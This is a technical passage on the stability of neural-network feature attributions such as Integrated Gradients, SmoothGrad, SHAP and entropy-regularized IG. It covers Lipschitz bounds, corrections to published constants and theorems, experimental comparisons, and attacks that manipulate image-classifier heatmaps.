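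Shrinking the radius does not solve the problem. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* notes that for very small r, the local ratio approaches the norm of the attribution's derivative, which is easy to compute if that derivative exists. But for the input gradient of a network made of linear layers and ReLUs, this derivative is zero at almost every input, so the estimate misses the gradient's jumps where ReLUs switch on or off.

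Some researchers average the change over random neighbours instead of taking the maximum, so that a few outliers do not determine the result. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average but not of the maximum. However, a rare but large jump has little effect on the average.

### Scale, and changes in the model

The 2018 ratio and max-sensitivity both fall if we simply make all scores smaller. Take the IG scores of y₁y₂ with baseline (0, 0), and move the input from (1, 1) to (1, 0.9):

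- A(x) = (x₁x₂/2, x₁x₂/2) changes by 0.071, so the ratio is 0.71.
- B(x) = A(x)/100 changes by 0.00071, so the ratio is 0.0071.

B looks a hundred times more stable, but it ranks the features identically and produces the same heatmap once the software adjusts the colours. Dividing the model's output by 100 has the same effect on IG. Comparing methods by their absolute ratios, as the 2018 study does, therefore partly compares the sizes of their scores.

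Scaling each attribution to length 1, as *FRInGe* does, removes this effect but can create new jumps. For F(y) = y₁ + y₂ with baseline (0, 0), IG is (x₁, x₂), which has Lipschitz constant 1. The scaled version is x/‖x‖, whose local slope, 1/‖x‖, grows without limit near the baseline.

Percentage changes have a similar weakness, because a feature with a tiny score can dominate the result. If a score goes from 0.001 to 0.002, that is a 100% change, even if the other scores are near 1 and do not change. IG gives a score of exactly zero to every pixel that equals its baseline value, so relative input stability divides by zero there unless the software handles such pixels separately.

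Agarwal and colleagues also object that the 2018 measure does not account for the model's behaviour. Two similar inputs may activate different neurons and still get the same label, in which case the explanation arguably should change. They therefore propose two variants that divide by the change in the network's internal representation or in its output logits. They tested seven methods, including a random control, on three tabular datasets with 100 test inputs each, and found none completely stable under any variant.

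They also bound relative input stability by the representation variant times L₁ · ‖h(x)‖/‖x‖, where h is a hidden layer with Lipschitz constant L₁. The published fraction is inverted, since the preceding line of the proof gives ‖x‖/‖h(x)‖. For example, with one feature and h(x) = x/2, x and h(x) change by the same relative amount, so the two measures are equal, but the published factor is 1/4.

Dividing by the change in output is a problem when that change is zero. For y₁ + y₂, the inputs (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) have the same output, and their IG scores differ by about 1%. The output variant divides this small change by the constant c, giving 141 if c = 0.0001 and 14,100 if c = 0.000001, so the result is not a useful measure of the attribution's stability.

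*There is More to Attention* (2025) uses another measure, Local Surrogate Stability, which penalizes an explanation that changes when the model's behaviour does not. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) likewise calls for a measure that separates the attribution method's faults from the network's. The counterexample |y₁ − y₂| shows why this separation is difficult. The two inputs on either side of the diagonal have the same output but opposite gradients, so the model's behaviour changes between them if we look at the gradient but not if we look at the output.

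Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want an exact account of everything that influenced the output, including unstable reactions to background noise. But learning about the phenomenon behind the data requires explanations that focus on what the model uses consistently, and these may have to be more stable than the model itself.

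### Stability with a given probability

Instead of looking for the worst neighbour, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, ask how often nearby inputs have similar explanations. Let u and v be two inputs drawn at random from the data. A model F is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant K, radius r and failure probability α if

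P( |F(u) − F(v)| ≤ K · ‖u − v‖, given that ‖u − v‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − α.

The corresponding property of an attribution method is its astuteness for a constant λ:

P( ‖A(u) − A(v)‖ ≤ λ · ‖u − v‖, given that ‖u − v‖ ≤ r ).

An astuteness of 1 means that practically all nearby pairs satisfy the inequality. (*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" for something else, namely the probability that the prediction stays the same when more features are added to an explanation.)

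The theorems cover three kinds of explainers, all of which work by removing features. SHAP appears in its exact form. Methods such as occlusion and CXPlain remove one feature at a time. RISE scores a feature by the model's average output over random masks that keep that feature. With Euclidean distance and n features, the results are:

| Explainer | Assumption about the model | λ | Astuteness |
|---|---|---|---|
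| SHAP | Probabilistically Lipschitz | 2√n · K | At least 1 − β, where β ≥ α |
| Removal of one feature at a time | Probabilistically Lipschitz | 2√n · K | At least 1 − α |
| RISE | Lipschitz without exceptions | √n · K | 1 |

The proof for SHAP resembles the earlier one for Shapley values, which gave the constant 2K for a single score. Combining n scores multiplies this constant by √n, so λ is 56K for MNIST, which has 784 pixels.

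SHAP evaluates the model at masked inputs, in which some features are zero. The model may be less smooth there than on real data, so β can be larger than α. For the bound to hold, β must be at least the probability that the Lipschitz inequality fails for at least one masked version of the pair.

Methods that remove one feature at a time need the same allowance, although Khan and colleagues state that their theorem for these methods requires no additional assumptions. Suppose all data lie in the square where both features are between 1 and 2, and let

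F(y) = max(0, 1 − y₁) · sin(1000y₂).

The model is zero on all the data, so α = 0 for every positive K. But removing feature 1 sets y₁ to zero, which makes the output sin(1000x₂). The score of feature 1 is therefore −sin(1000x₂), whose slope reaches 1,000, while λ can be as small as we like.

None of the theorems covers IG or the input gradient, and a similar result for IG would be false. The model |y₁ − y₂| has K = √2 and α = 0, so the formula for SHAP would give λ = 4 and an astuteness of 1. With inputs spread evenly over the unit square and r = 0.01, about 0.6% of nearby pairs lie on opposite sides of the diagonal, and IG violates the inequality for almost all of them. Its astuteness is about 0.994, so it falls short of 1 but is still very high for an attribution with no finite Lipschitz constant. This may reassure a user who cares about typical inputs, but it offers no protection against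 someone who deliberately looks for inputs near the diagonal.

Khan and colleagues trained four-layer networks with no, weak or strong limits on the Lipschitz constant of each layer. With stronger limits, the astuteness of SHAP, RISE and CXPlain reached 1 at smaller values of λ. This supports the idea that smoother models have more stable removal-based explanations. However, they computed SHAP for neural networks with a gradient-based approximation, and the proof for exact SHAP does not directly apply to it.

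They also compared measured astuteness with the lower bound from the theorems, using four types of classifiers on seven datasets. In every case, the measured curve was above the predicted one on average, by between 0.003 and 0.761 on a scale from 0 to 1. They set r to the median distance between training inputs, so half of all pairs counted as nearby and the test covered fairly broad smoothness. The bounds do not predict which method is more stable. RISE has the smallest λ in the theorems but was consistently the least astute of the three in a direct comparison.

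The ranking of attribution methods by astuteness can reverse when the model changes. On HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, Khan and colleagues averaged astuteness over values of λ from 0.1 to 1.1. LIME scored higher than SHAP for a neural network (0.506 versus 0.130) but lower for logistic regression (0.045 versus 0.177). These differences may partly reflect the size of the attributions, because dividing them all by 100 can raise astuteness at a given λ but cannot lower it.

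## Averaging and reweighting gradients to obtain stable attributions

The input gradient of a ReLU network jumps at kinks, and IG can jump too. Instead of changing the network, we can change the attribution method so that it averages over these jumps or gives them less weight. One averaging method is SmoothGrad:

SG(x) = E[∇F(x + z)].

Here E is the expected value, and z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every feature.

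### Why averaging makes the gradient Lipschitz

For F(u) = |u|, the gradient is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. The noisy input u + z is positive with probability Φ(u/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Therefore

SG(u) = Φ(u/s) − (1 − Φ(u/s)) = 2Φ(u/s) − 1.

This score rises smoothly from −1 to 1. It is steepest at zero, where its slope is 2/(√(2π) · s), or about 0.80/s. With s = 0.1, SmoothGrad has a Lipschitz constant of about 8, while the plain gradient is not Lipschitz continuous.

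The same happens in any network of linear layers and ReLUs, because its gradient is bounded even though it jumps. If p is the density of the noise, we can write the average as an integral over the noisy inputs y:

SG(x) = ∫ ∇F(y) · p(y − x) dy.

Changing x moves the bell curve p but leaves ∇F(y), with all its jumps, where it was. If the gradient is never longer than B, then

‖SG(x) − SG(x̄)‖ ≤ B · ∫ |p(y − x) − p(y − x̄)| dy ≤ √(2/π) · (B/s) · ‖x − x̄‖.

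The function |u| attains the bound, since √(2/π) is about 0.80 and B = 1 for |u|, so no smaller constant works for all models. The number of features does not appear in the bound.

Averaging IG over noise in the input also removes its jumps. For |y₁ − y₂| with baseline (0, 0), IG₁ differs by 2 between (1, 1.005) and (1, 0.995), but with s = 0.1 the averaged score differs by only 0.056. The averaged scores are complete for the average output over the noisy inputs rather than for the output at x, so at (1, 1) they sum to 0.113 although the model's output there is 0.

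### Checking the published constants

In their 2021 paper on SmoothGrad and LIME, Agarwal and colleagues give the smaller constant B/(2s). For |u| this is 0.5/s, which is too small, because SmoothGrad's slope at zero is 0.80/s. Their proof defines B as a bound on the gradient's Euclidean length, which is 1 for |u|. The constant would be large enough if B were instead the full range of the gradient, which is 2. The constant is also too small without the kink at zero. If we replace |u| by its softplus version with β = 10, the gradient still never exceeds 1, and with s = 1 the slope of SmoothGrad at zero is 0.79, compared with a constant of 0.5.

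The published constant is too small because its proof misses a factor of 2. The proof treats the integral of |p(y − x) − p(y − x̄)| as the total variation distance between the two noise distributions, but that distance is half the integral. Pinsker's inequality then correctly bounds the distance by ‖x − x̄‖/(2s). Restoring the factor gives the constant B/s, which is valid and only slightly larger than the best possible one. As the paper concludes, the constant still grows with the gradient, falls with the noise level and does not depend on the number of features.

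*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* gives a bound that uses the size of the output instead of the gradient:

2 · sup|F| / s².

A bound without gradients is possible because of Stein's lemma, which Agarwal and colleagues use to write SmoothGrad without derivatives:

SG(x) = E[z · F(x + z)] / s².

Differentiating this along any direction gives E[F(x + z) · (n² − 1)]/s², where n is the noise in that direction divided by s. The published bound follows because |n² − 1| is at most n² + 1, which has an average of 2. The actual average of |n² − 1| is 0.97, so the constant could be about half as large.

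Adding a constant to F does not change its gradient, so we can also shift F to make sup|F| as small as possible. If F is a probability, subtracting 1/2 puts it between −1/2 and 1/2, and the published bound becomes 1/s². If the gradient bound B is 10, this bound is smaller than 0.80B/s whenever s is above 0.125.

Both bounds apply to the exact expected value, but software averages over a finite number of noisy copies. If it reuses the same 50 noise values for every input, SmoothGrad for |u| is an average of 50 step functions and has jumps of 0.04. If it draws new noise each time, two explanations of u = 0 typically differ by about 0.2. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the sampling error is below ε with high probability if the number of copies is at least proportional to (B/ε)² times the logarithm of the number of features.

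In experiments on one simulated and two real tabular datasets, SmoothGrad became stable with about 200 noisy copies of each input. It needed fewer copies when the noise was smaller, probably because the gradient varies less within a small neighbourhood, which reduces the sampling error. The Lipschitz bound, however, improves with larger noise. The networks used ELU, an activation function whose derivative is continuous in its standard form, so the experiments did not test averaging across kinks.

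### Noise that leaves the box

SmoothGrad's Gaussian noise makes a black pixel value negative half the time, so an image with 1,000 black values stays inside the image box with probability at most 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. SmoothGrad therefore requires a model that is defined outside the box, and its result depends on how the model behaves at inputs that never occur. Most networks accept any real numbers, but a model containing √y is undefined where y is negative.

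Clipping the noisy values to the range from 0 to 1 avoids this problem. The gradients at the clipped inputs still have length at most B, so the constant 0.80B/s still holds. But clipping changes the average gradient, because it makes the noisy copies of a black pixel brighter than the original by 0.40s on average. The average is also generally no longer the gradient of a smoothed model, so Stein's formula does not apply.

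Differentiating through the clipping step causes a different problem, because it can make a constant gradient vary with the input. The model F(y) = y has gradient 1 everywhere, but clipping makes the derivative zero for every noisy copy outside the range. With s = 0.1, the average gradient is therefore 1/2 at y = 0 and practically 1 at y = 0.5. The slope of the average gradient at y = 0 is 0.40/s = 4, which is also its Lipschitz constant.

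We could instead draw only noise that keeps the input in the box. Restricting Gaussian noise to an interval cannot increase its variance, so the Lipschitz constant is at most B/s. However, restricting the noise brightens a black pixel by 0.80s on average, twice as much as clipping does.

### Stability and fidelity

More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant, but it also makes the score depend less on the model's behaviour at x. For |u|, the plain gradient at u = 0.1 is 1:

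| Noise s | Steepest slope of SmoothGrad | Score at u = 0.1 | Inputs where the score is below 0.95 in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80 | 1.00 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.68 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | −2 to 2 |

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, analyse a similar tradeoff, but they use "stability" to mean how little an attribution changes when the network is trained on different data. They note that this kind of stability does not imply robustness to adversarial changes to the input.

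For a version of SmoothGrad that rescales noisy inputs to limit their length, their bound on the instability is proportional to

s^(−1/(1 + βc)).

Here β measures how smooth the training loss is (it is not the softplus parameter), and c controls the size of the training steps. If βc = 1, the noise must be four times as large to halve the bound. Ye and Farnia conclude that SmoothGrad has a lower bound than the plain gradient, but this requires enough noise, because the SmoothGrad bound grows without limit as s approaches zero.

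They define fidelity error as the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed attributions and bound it by a multiple of s√n for n features. Such a bound is easy to derive if the model's gradient has Lipschitz constant L. The noise typically has length s√n, so it changes the gradient by at most about L · s√n.

Smoothing leaves the gradient of y₁y₂ unchanged, because that gradient is linear and the noise averages out. It therefore adds no fidelity error and does not improve stability. For |u|, the fidelity error has no bound proportional to s, because just to the right of zero the plain gradient is 1 and the smoothed one is almost 0, however small s is.

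To test stability, Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and explained both networks' predictions on the same test images. They took the 500 highest-scoring pixels from each network and divided the number that appeared in both groups by the number that appeared in at least one. They used 100 noisy copies of each image, with a noise level of 15% of the pixel range.

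| Attribution | Overlap without smoothing | Overlap with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.085 | 0.163 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap, but even at 0.163, the two networks shared only about 140 of the 500 pixels. The overlap rose in all 16 comparisons, which also covered different training recipes, architectures and attribution methods. A measure of overall image similarity fell in two of them and stayed the same in one. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the fidelity error grew with the noise level.

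However, a smoothed attribution can differ from the plain gradient without being worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad has the same expected value as a simplified version of LIME, which fits a linear function to the model's outputs at the noisy inputs by least squares. The averaged gradient is therefore the best linear fit to the model over the range of the noise.

At a point just to the right of zero on |u|, with s = 0.1, a slope of 1 predicts changes in output with a mean squared error of 0.02, while the SmoothGrad slope of almost 0 has an error of 0.01. This helps explain why Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing often improved fidelity, since their infidelity measure also compares predicted and actual changes in output. How much noise to use depends on how large an input change the explanation should describe.

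### Certificates for bounded attributions

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, seek a guarantee for any attribution whose length never exceeds some M, without assumptions about the network. They average the attribution over random points in a ball of radius r around the input. For two inputs closer than 2r, the balls overlap, and the overlapping part contributes equally to both averages. If h is the averaged attribution, it follows that

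‖h(x) − h(x̄)‖ ≤ a, with a = M · V_U/V_S.

V_S is the volume of one ball, and V_U is the volume that belongs to exactly one of the two.

Wang and Kong want to certify the direction of the attribution. They measure it by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Their theorem gives the lower bound

‖h(x)‖ / √(‖h(x)‖² + a²).

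This lower bound on the cosine similarity cannot be correct in general, because it is positive for every nonzero h(x) and so rules out a reversal of the attribution. For example, the gradient of |u| averaged over the interval from u − r to u + r is u/r. This average is 0.1 at u = 0.1r and −0.1 at u = −0.1r, so the cosine similarity is −1, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45.

The formula is the cosine after a change of length a at right angles to h(x). A change of the same length that also points partly back towards zero can turn the vector further. If a is smaller than ‖h(x)‖, the correct lower bound is

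√(1 − a²/‖h(x)‖²).

If a is larger, as in the example, the bound on the change does not rule out any direction. The two formulas nearly agree for high similarities. Certifying a similarity of 0.9 requires a to be at most 0.48 times ‖h(x)‖ under the published formula and at most 0.44 times under the corrected one.

With many features, two balls have little overlap even when their centres are much closer than 2r. With n features, a random point in a ball typically lies only about r/√n from the centre along any given direction, so a shift of a few times that length separates the balls almost completely. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the corrected formula gives a certificate only for perturbations shorter than about 0.0035r, because a is at least M for longer ones. For MNIST digits, with 784 pixels, the limit is about 0.048r.

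Wang and Kong also attacked the attributions directly and measured the rank correlation between the scores before and after the attack. On a normally trained network, smoothing raised this correlation for IG from 0.17 to 0.38. On three robustly trained networks, it lowered the correlation slightly, for example from 0.51 to 0.45.

We can also certify individual pixels instead of the whole attribution. Randomized smoothing, as Wang and Kong describe, was already a way to certify that no small perturbation changes a classifier's label. To apply it to an attribution, give each pixel one of two labels, for example "in the top half of the scores" or "in the bottom half". Then add Gaussian noise to the input many times and record the more common label. If a pixel has this label with probability p, it stays the more common one for every perturbation shorter than

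s · Φ⁻¹(p).

This works for any attribution method, even one with jumps, because it uses only the labels. For example, for the function |y₁ − y₂| at (1, 0.9) with s = 0.1, the label "feature 1 has a higher IG score than feature 2" has probability 0.76. The certified radius is 0.071, which is exactly the distance to the diagonal y₁ = y₂, where the order reverses.

Such a certificate gives no information about the size of a score. Software also has to estimate p from a sample. If a pixel has the same label in all 100 noisy copies, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5s. To have the same confidence for all 50,176 pixels of an image at once, we have to lower the radius to 0.98s.

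### Entropy-regularized Integrated Gradients

The variant of IG by Myana and colleagues, entropy-regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), divides each small change in output along the path among the features instead of averaging over noise. If gᵢ is the partial derivative for feature i at a point on the path, that feature's share is

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ).

The score of feature i is the integral of wᵢ dF along the path. The shares wᵢ add up to 1, so ERIG is complete. Myana and colleagues derive the formula for the shares from maximum entropy, taking the most evenly spread shares among those whose weighted average of gᵢ² reaches a chosen level.

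The temperature τ determines how evenly. For F(y) = 2y₁, which ignores the second feature, the scores at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) are:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 2 | 0 |
| ERIG, τ = 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| ERIG, τ = 1,000 | 1.002 | 0.998 |

ERIG gives every feature a positive share, even one the model never uses, which violates the sensitivity axiom. At high temperatures, the scores hardly distinguish the two features.

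Myana and colleagues derive their stability bound by splitting the change in the attribution into two terms. The model-response term measures the effect of changing the rate at which the output grows along the path while the shares stay fixed. Since the shares add up to 1, this term is at most (K + LD/2) times the change in input, where K and L are the Lipschitz constants of the model and its gradient, and D is the length of the path.

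The weight-variation term keeps the rate fixed and changes the shares. When the input moves by a small distance η, the gradient at time t moves by at most Ltη, and the vector of squared derivatives by about 2K · Ltη at most. The softmax with temperature τ multiplies this by at most 1/(2τ), so the shares change by at most KLtη/τ. The output grows at a rate of at most KD, and t averages 1/2, which gives the bound

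K²LD/(2τ) · η.

The total bound never falls below K + LD/2, no matter how high the temperature is, so the theorem cannot explain why the measured changes are thousands of times smaller for ERIG than for IG.

At a very high temperature, each of the n features receives the same score, (F(x) − F(x′))/n, so the attribution vector has length |F(x) − F(x′)|/√n. If F has Lipschitz constant K, the attribution has Lipschitz constant K/√n, which is K/388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. This holds even for models with kinks. But the attribution contains only the total change in output and no information about which pixels caused it.

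At ordinary temperatures, ERIG removes IG's jumps at some kinks but can still jump at others. For |y₁ − y₂|, the two squared derivatives are both 1, so both scores are |x₁ − x₂|/2 and IG's jump disappears. For max(y₁, y₂) with τ = 3, the scores are (0.58, 0.42) at (1, 0.999) and (0.42, 0.58) at (1, 1.001). This jump of about 0.17 is smaller than IG's jump of 1, but ERIG still has no finite Lipschitz constant for this function.

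In an appendix on ReLU networks, Myana and colleagues replace the network with its average over Gaussian noise, which has a Lipschitz gradient. Their theorem applies to this smoothed network for every noise level s > 0. As s shrinks, the smoothed network's output approaches the original's, but the gradient's Lipschitz constant L can grow in proportion to 1/s. The theorem therefore gives no finite constant for the original ReLU network, which is the one they explain in their experiments.

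### Why the measured improvements differ so much

Myana and colleagues tested ERIG with τ = 3 on six ImageNet networks. They used a black baseline, 200 steps and 100 images, and changed each image 50 times with random noise of up to 0.1 per value. They also tested networks trained on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of cat and dog photographs. The last row shows one of these networks. Their version of relative input stability divides the lengths of whole vectors, not individual scores. Lower values mean greater stability on both measures.

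| Network | Max-sensitivity, IG | Max-sensitivity, ERIG | IG/ERIG | Relative input stability, IG | Relative input stability, ERIG | IG/ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.687 | 0.000086 | 8,000 | 30.3 | 1.07 | 28 |
| EfficientNet | 0.346 | 0.000067 | 5,200 | 18.8 | 1.27 | 15 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.902 | 0.00010 | 9,000 | 23.1 | 2.20 | 11 |
| ViT-Base | 0.468 | 0.00030 | 1,600 | 20.6 | 4.95 | 4.2 |
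| EVA-02 | 0.656 | 0.000067 | 9,800 | 134 | 1.60 | 84 |
| DeiT3 | 0.641 | 0.000039 | 16,000 | 42.1 | 0.76 | 56 |
| ViT-B, pets | 0.606 | 0.0064 | 95 | 10.2 | 26.0 | 0.39 |

Max-sensitivity falls if a method produces smaller scores, but relative input stability does not. On ResNet101, ERIG improves on IG by a factor of 8,000 in max-sensitivity but only 28 in relative input stability. Dividing the first factor by the second suggests that ERIG's attribution vectors were roughly 280 times shorter than IG's, which accounts for most of the fall in max-sensitivity. On the pet photographs, ERIG's attributions changed less than IG's in absolute terms but more relative to their size.

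The paper's headline figure for ImageNet is an average improvement of about 55 times over the next-best method. This figure combines these two measures with the local Lipschitz constant, which also depends on scale. For relative input stability alone, the average improvement is about 7 times.

Even relative input stability can be misleading if all scores are nearly equal. Suppose the scores of two features change from (1.00, 1.01) to (1.01, 1.00). The vector changes by only 1% of its length, but the ranking of the features reverses. A large value shared by all scores can hide instability in the small differences that distinguish the features.

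At τ = 3, those differences are still informative. In tests that insert or delete pixels in order of their scores, ERIG performed about as well as the best competing method, with an average lead of 0.44%. These tests use only the ranking, so the small size of the scores does not affect the results. ERIG's heatmaps also matched the outlines of objects better than IG's on all six ImageNet networks.

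Myana and colleagues varied the temperature τ from 0.001 to 1,000 on three networks. Fidelity and the match with object outlines were best at intermediate temperatures. Instability fell sharply up to about τ = 3 and then levelled off, while a separate measure of noise in the heatmap kept improving as τ rose. Choosing the temperature by stability or noise alone would therefore favour nearly uniform scores.

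One variant multiplies each share by the sign of the gradient. It matched object outlines even better but was much less stable. On ResNet101, its relative input stability was 41.6, worse than IG's. The sign jumps when a partial derivative passes through zero, so this variant can reintroduce discontinuities in the attributions even when the model is smooth.

When Myana and colleagues averaged IG over 10 noisy copies, its max-sensitivity improved on all six ImageNet networks, but its relative input stability worsened on three. On ResNet101, max-sensitivity fell from 0.69 to 0.28, while relative input stability rose from 30 to 141 (lower is better for both). Averaging can shorten the attribution vector because gradients with opposite signs cancel, and 10 copies may leave considerable sampling noise.

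They also searched for harmful perturbations instead of drawing them at random. ERIG remained more stable than IG on all six networks, but random noise had missed much of ERIG's instability on some of them. On EfficientNet, the search raised ERIG's relative change 11-fold, from 1.27 to 14.2, and IG's 3.5-fold, from 18.8 to 65.

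## Attacks and training experiments that change the model's curvature

SmoothGrad and ERIG leave the model unchanged, but training can lower M and L because both depend on the network's weights and activation functions.

### How the weights limit M and L

Take a network with one hidden layer,

F(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · σ(wⱼ · x),

where σ is a smooth activation function, the vectors wⱼ are the rows of a weight matrix W, and the numbers vⱼ are the output weights. (Biases would not change the argument.) By the chain rule,

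∇F(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · σ′(wⱼ · x) · wⱼ.

If the slope of σ never exceeds S₁, the gradient's length is at most

S₁ · ‖W‖ · ‖v‖.

Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. No partial derivative exceeds the length of the gradient, so this also bounds M.

Differentiating again replaces σ′ by σ″ and brings in wⱼ a second time. If σ″ never exceeds S₂ in absolute value, the norm of the Hessian, and therefore L, is at most

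S₂ · maxⱼ|vⱼ| · ‖W‖².

The matrix W affects the change in the gradient twice, because it determines both how far a change in input moves the hidden units and how much their new slopes alter the gradient.

Softplus has S₁ = 1 and S₂ = β/4. The softplus version of |y₁ − y₂| has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and two output weights of 1, so ‖W‖ = 2 and ‖v‖ = √2. For β = 10, this gives:

| Quantity | Bound from the weights | True value |
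|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| L | 10 | 10 |

The bound on the gradient is twice the true value because it assumes that both hidden units have slope 1 and push the gradient in the same direction. In fact their slopes add up to 1, and they push in opposite directions.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that β alone does not determine a network's curvature. A softplus network with β = 100 computes the same function as one with β = 10 whose first-layer weights are ten times as large and whose output weights are a tenth as large. The bound on L is also the same for both networks, because β falls by a factor of 10, ‖W‖² rises by a factor of 100, and the output weights fall by a factor of 10. A small β therefore helps only if training does not enlarge the weights to compensate. In their experiments,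 the weight norms stayed similar for different values of β.

They also prove a bound on the Hessian for fully connected networks of any depth. In a simplified version, suppose a network has k hidden layers with softplus, a linear output, and the same spectral norm w for every weight matrix. The gradient's length is then at most w^(k+1), and

L ≤ (β/4) · (w^(k+2) + w^(k+3) + ... + w^(2k+1)).

With ten hidden layers and β = 10, the bounds are:

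| Norm of each weight matrix | Gradient at most | L at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 86 | 37,000 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 10 million |

These bounds are loose for deep networks because they multiply the worst cases of all the layers. They assume that every layer stretches a change in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, and that the units bend as sharply as possible at the same input. One of the networks that Dombrowski and colleagues trained has six weight layers with an average norm of 11.2, and β = 10. Using this norm for every layer gives a bound of about 10¹² on L, but the Hessian norms they measured averaged 92. (The comparison is rough, because the network contains max pooling, which the theorem does not cover, and an average can be well below the maximum.)

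### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

If every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and no activation function has a slope above 1, the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. M is then also at most 1, so a pixel's IG score cannot exceed the pixel's distance from its baseline value, and a jump in the score cannot exceed twice that distance.

But bounding the gradient does not bound its rate of change. For every positive c, sin(cy)/c has Lipschitz constant 1, while its gradient has Lipschitz constant c. The earlier example, sin(100y)/100, is the case c = 100. With ReLU there may be no finite L. For example, dividing |y₁ − y₂| by √2 lowers its Lipschitz constant to 1, but IG₁ still jumps by 1.41, down from 2.

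A theorem in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* appears to contradict this. It states that if a model has Lipschitz constant K near an input, the input gradient has a Lipschitz constant of order K there. The proof bounds the difference between two gradients by 2K, since each has length at most K, and then divides by the distance between the two inputs. That distance can be arbitrarily small, so the quotient can be arbitrarily large. The function sin(cy)/c is a counterexample, since K stays at 1 while the gradient's Lipschitz constant grows with c.

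A smooth activation function closes this gap. In the table above, weight norms of 1 give M ≤ 1 and L ≤ 25, so by Theorem 4 each IG score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 13.5 on the image box.

We can also try to move the kinks instead of smoothing them. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* describes a training method, MMR, that enlarges the region around each training input in which a ReLU network is linear. The plain gradient is constant in that region. This helps IG less, because IG also depends on the kinks between the baseline and the input.

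### Attacks that choose the explanation

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how much damage high curvature can do. Earlier attacks had changed explanations without aiming for a particular result. The 2019 attack starts with an image x and an unrelated target heatmap h*, and looks for an altered image u that looks like x, has almost the same output and produces the target heatmap. It does this by minimizing

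‖A(u) − h*‖² + γ · ‖F(u) − F(x)‖²,

where A is the attribution, F here stands for all of the network's outputs, and γ sets how strongly the attack preserves them.

Gradient descent on this expression needs the derivative of the attribution, which involves the network's second derivatives. For ReLU these are zero almost everywhere, so they give the attacker no direction to follow. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus during the search, usually raising β from 10 to 100, and then tested the result on the original ReLU network.

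They attacked six methods: the input gradient, Gradient × Input, IG, layerwise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation (which discards negative values while computing the gradient) and pattern attribution (which combines the weights with patterns learned from data). They tested each method on 100 ImageNet photographs with the image classifier VGG-16, and computed IG with a black baseline and 30 steps.

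The attack closely reproduced the target for all six methods. In one example, a picture of a dog received the heatmap of a cat. No image changed its predicted class, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. The attack on the plain gradient worked about as well on three other architectures.

Completeness does not protect IG from the attack, because it fixes only the sum of the signed scores, while the attack compares heatmaps of absolute values scaled to add up to 1.

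An attacker can change IG heatmaps without attacking IG directly. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* altered 200 ImageNet photographs to change a simple gradient-based heatmap, which takes much less computation than IG. The altered photographs also changed the IG heatmaps, considerably more than they changed the SmoothGrad heatmaps.

### A bound on the gradient's direction

To explain the attack, Dombrowski and colleagues consider the set of all inputs with the same output as x. For a smooth model this set is normally a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the attacker moves along the surface, the gradient's direction can change only as fast as the surface bends. They prove that, for a softplus network,

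‖n(u) − n(x)‖ ≤ β · C · d(u, x),

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, d is the length of the shortest route from x to u within the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the weights.

The curvature of a level surface of F is at most the norm of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. For F(y) = y₁² + y₂², the level surfaces are circles around the origin and the Hessian has norm 2 everywhere. On the circle of radius 1, the gradient has length 2, so the ratio is 1. On the circle of radius 0.1, the gradient has length 0.2, so the ratio is 10. Moving a distance of 0.05 turns the gradient by 2.9 degrees on the larger circle and by 29 degrees on the smaller one, although L, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, is 2 on both.

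This is why the theorem requires a minimum length for the gradient. It also requires the part of the surface near x to be connected. For the softplus version of |y₁ − y₂|, the inputs with a given output above the minimum form two parallel lines, one on each side of the diagonal. The lines have no curvature, but the gradient points in opposite directions on them. An attacker who can step from one line to the other reverses the explanation, and the theorem does not limit this change because the lines are not connected. The theorem also covers only the plain gradient, although the attack works on IG too.

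### Replacing ReLU only in the explanation

The bound is proportional to β, so Dombrowski and colleagues suggest computing the explanation with softplus in place of ReLU, while still using the original network for the prediction. They recommend a β of about 1. On manipulated images, lowering β brought back the original heatmap. For all six methods, the smoothed explanations were also much harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed ones when attacked directly. This smoothing protected explanations about as well as SmoothGrad but needed only one forward and backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one for every noisy copy.

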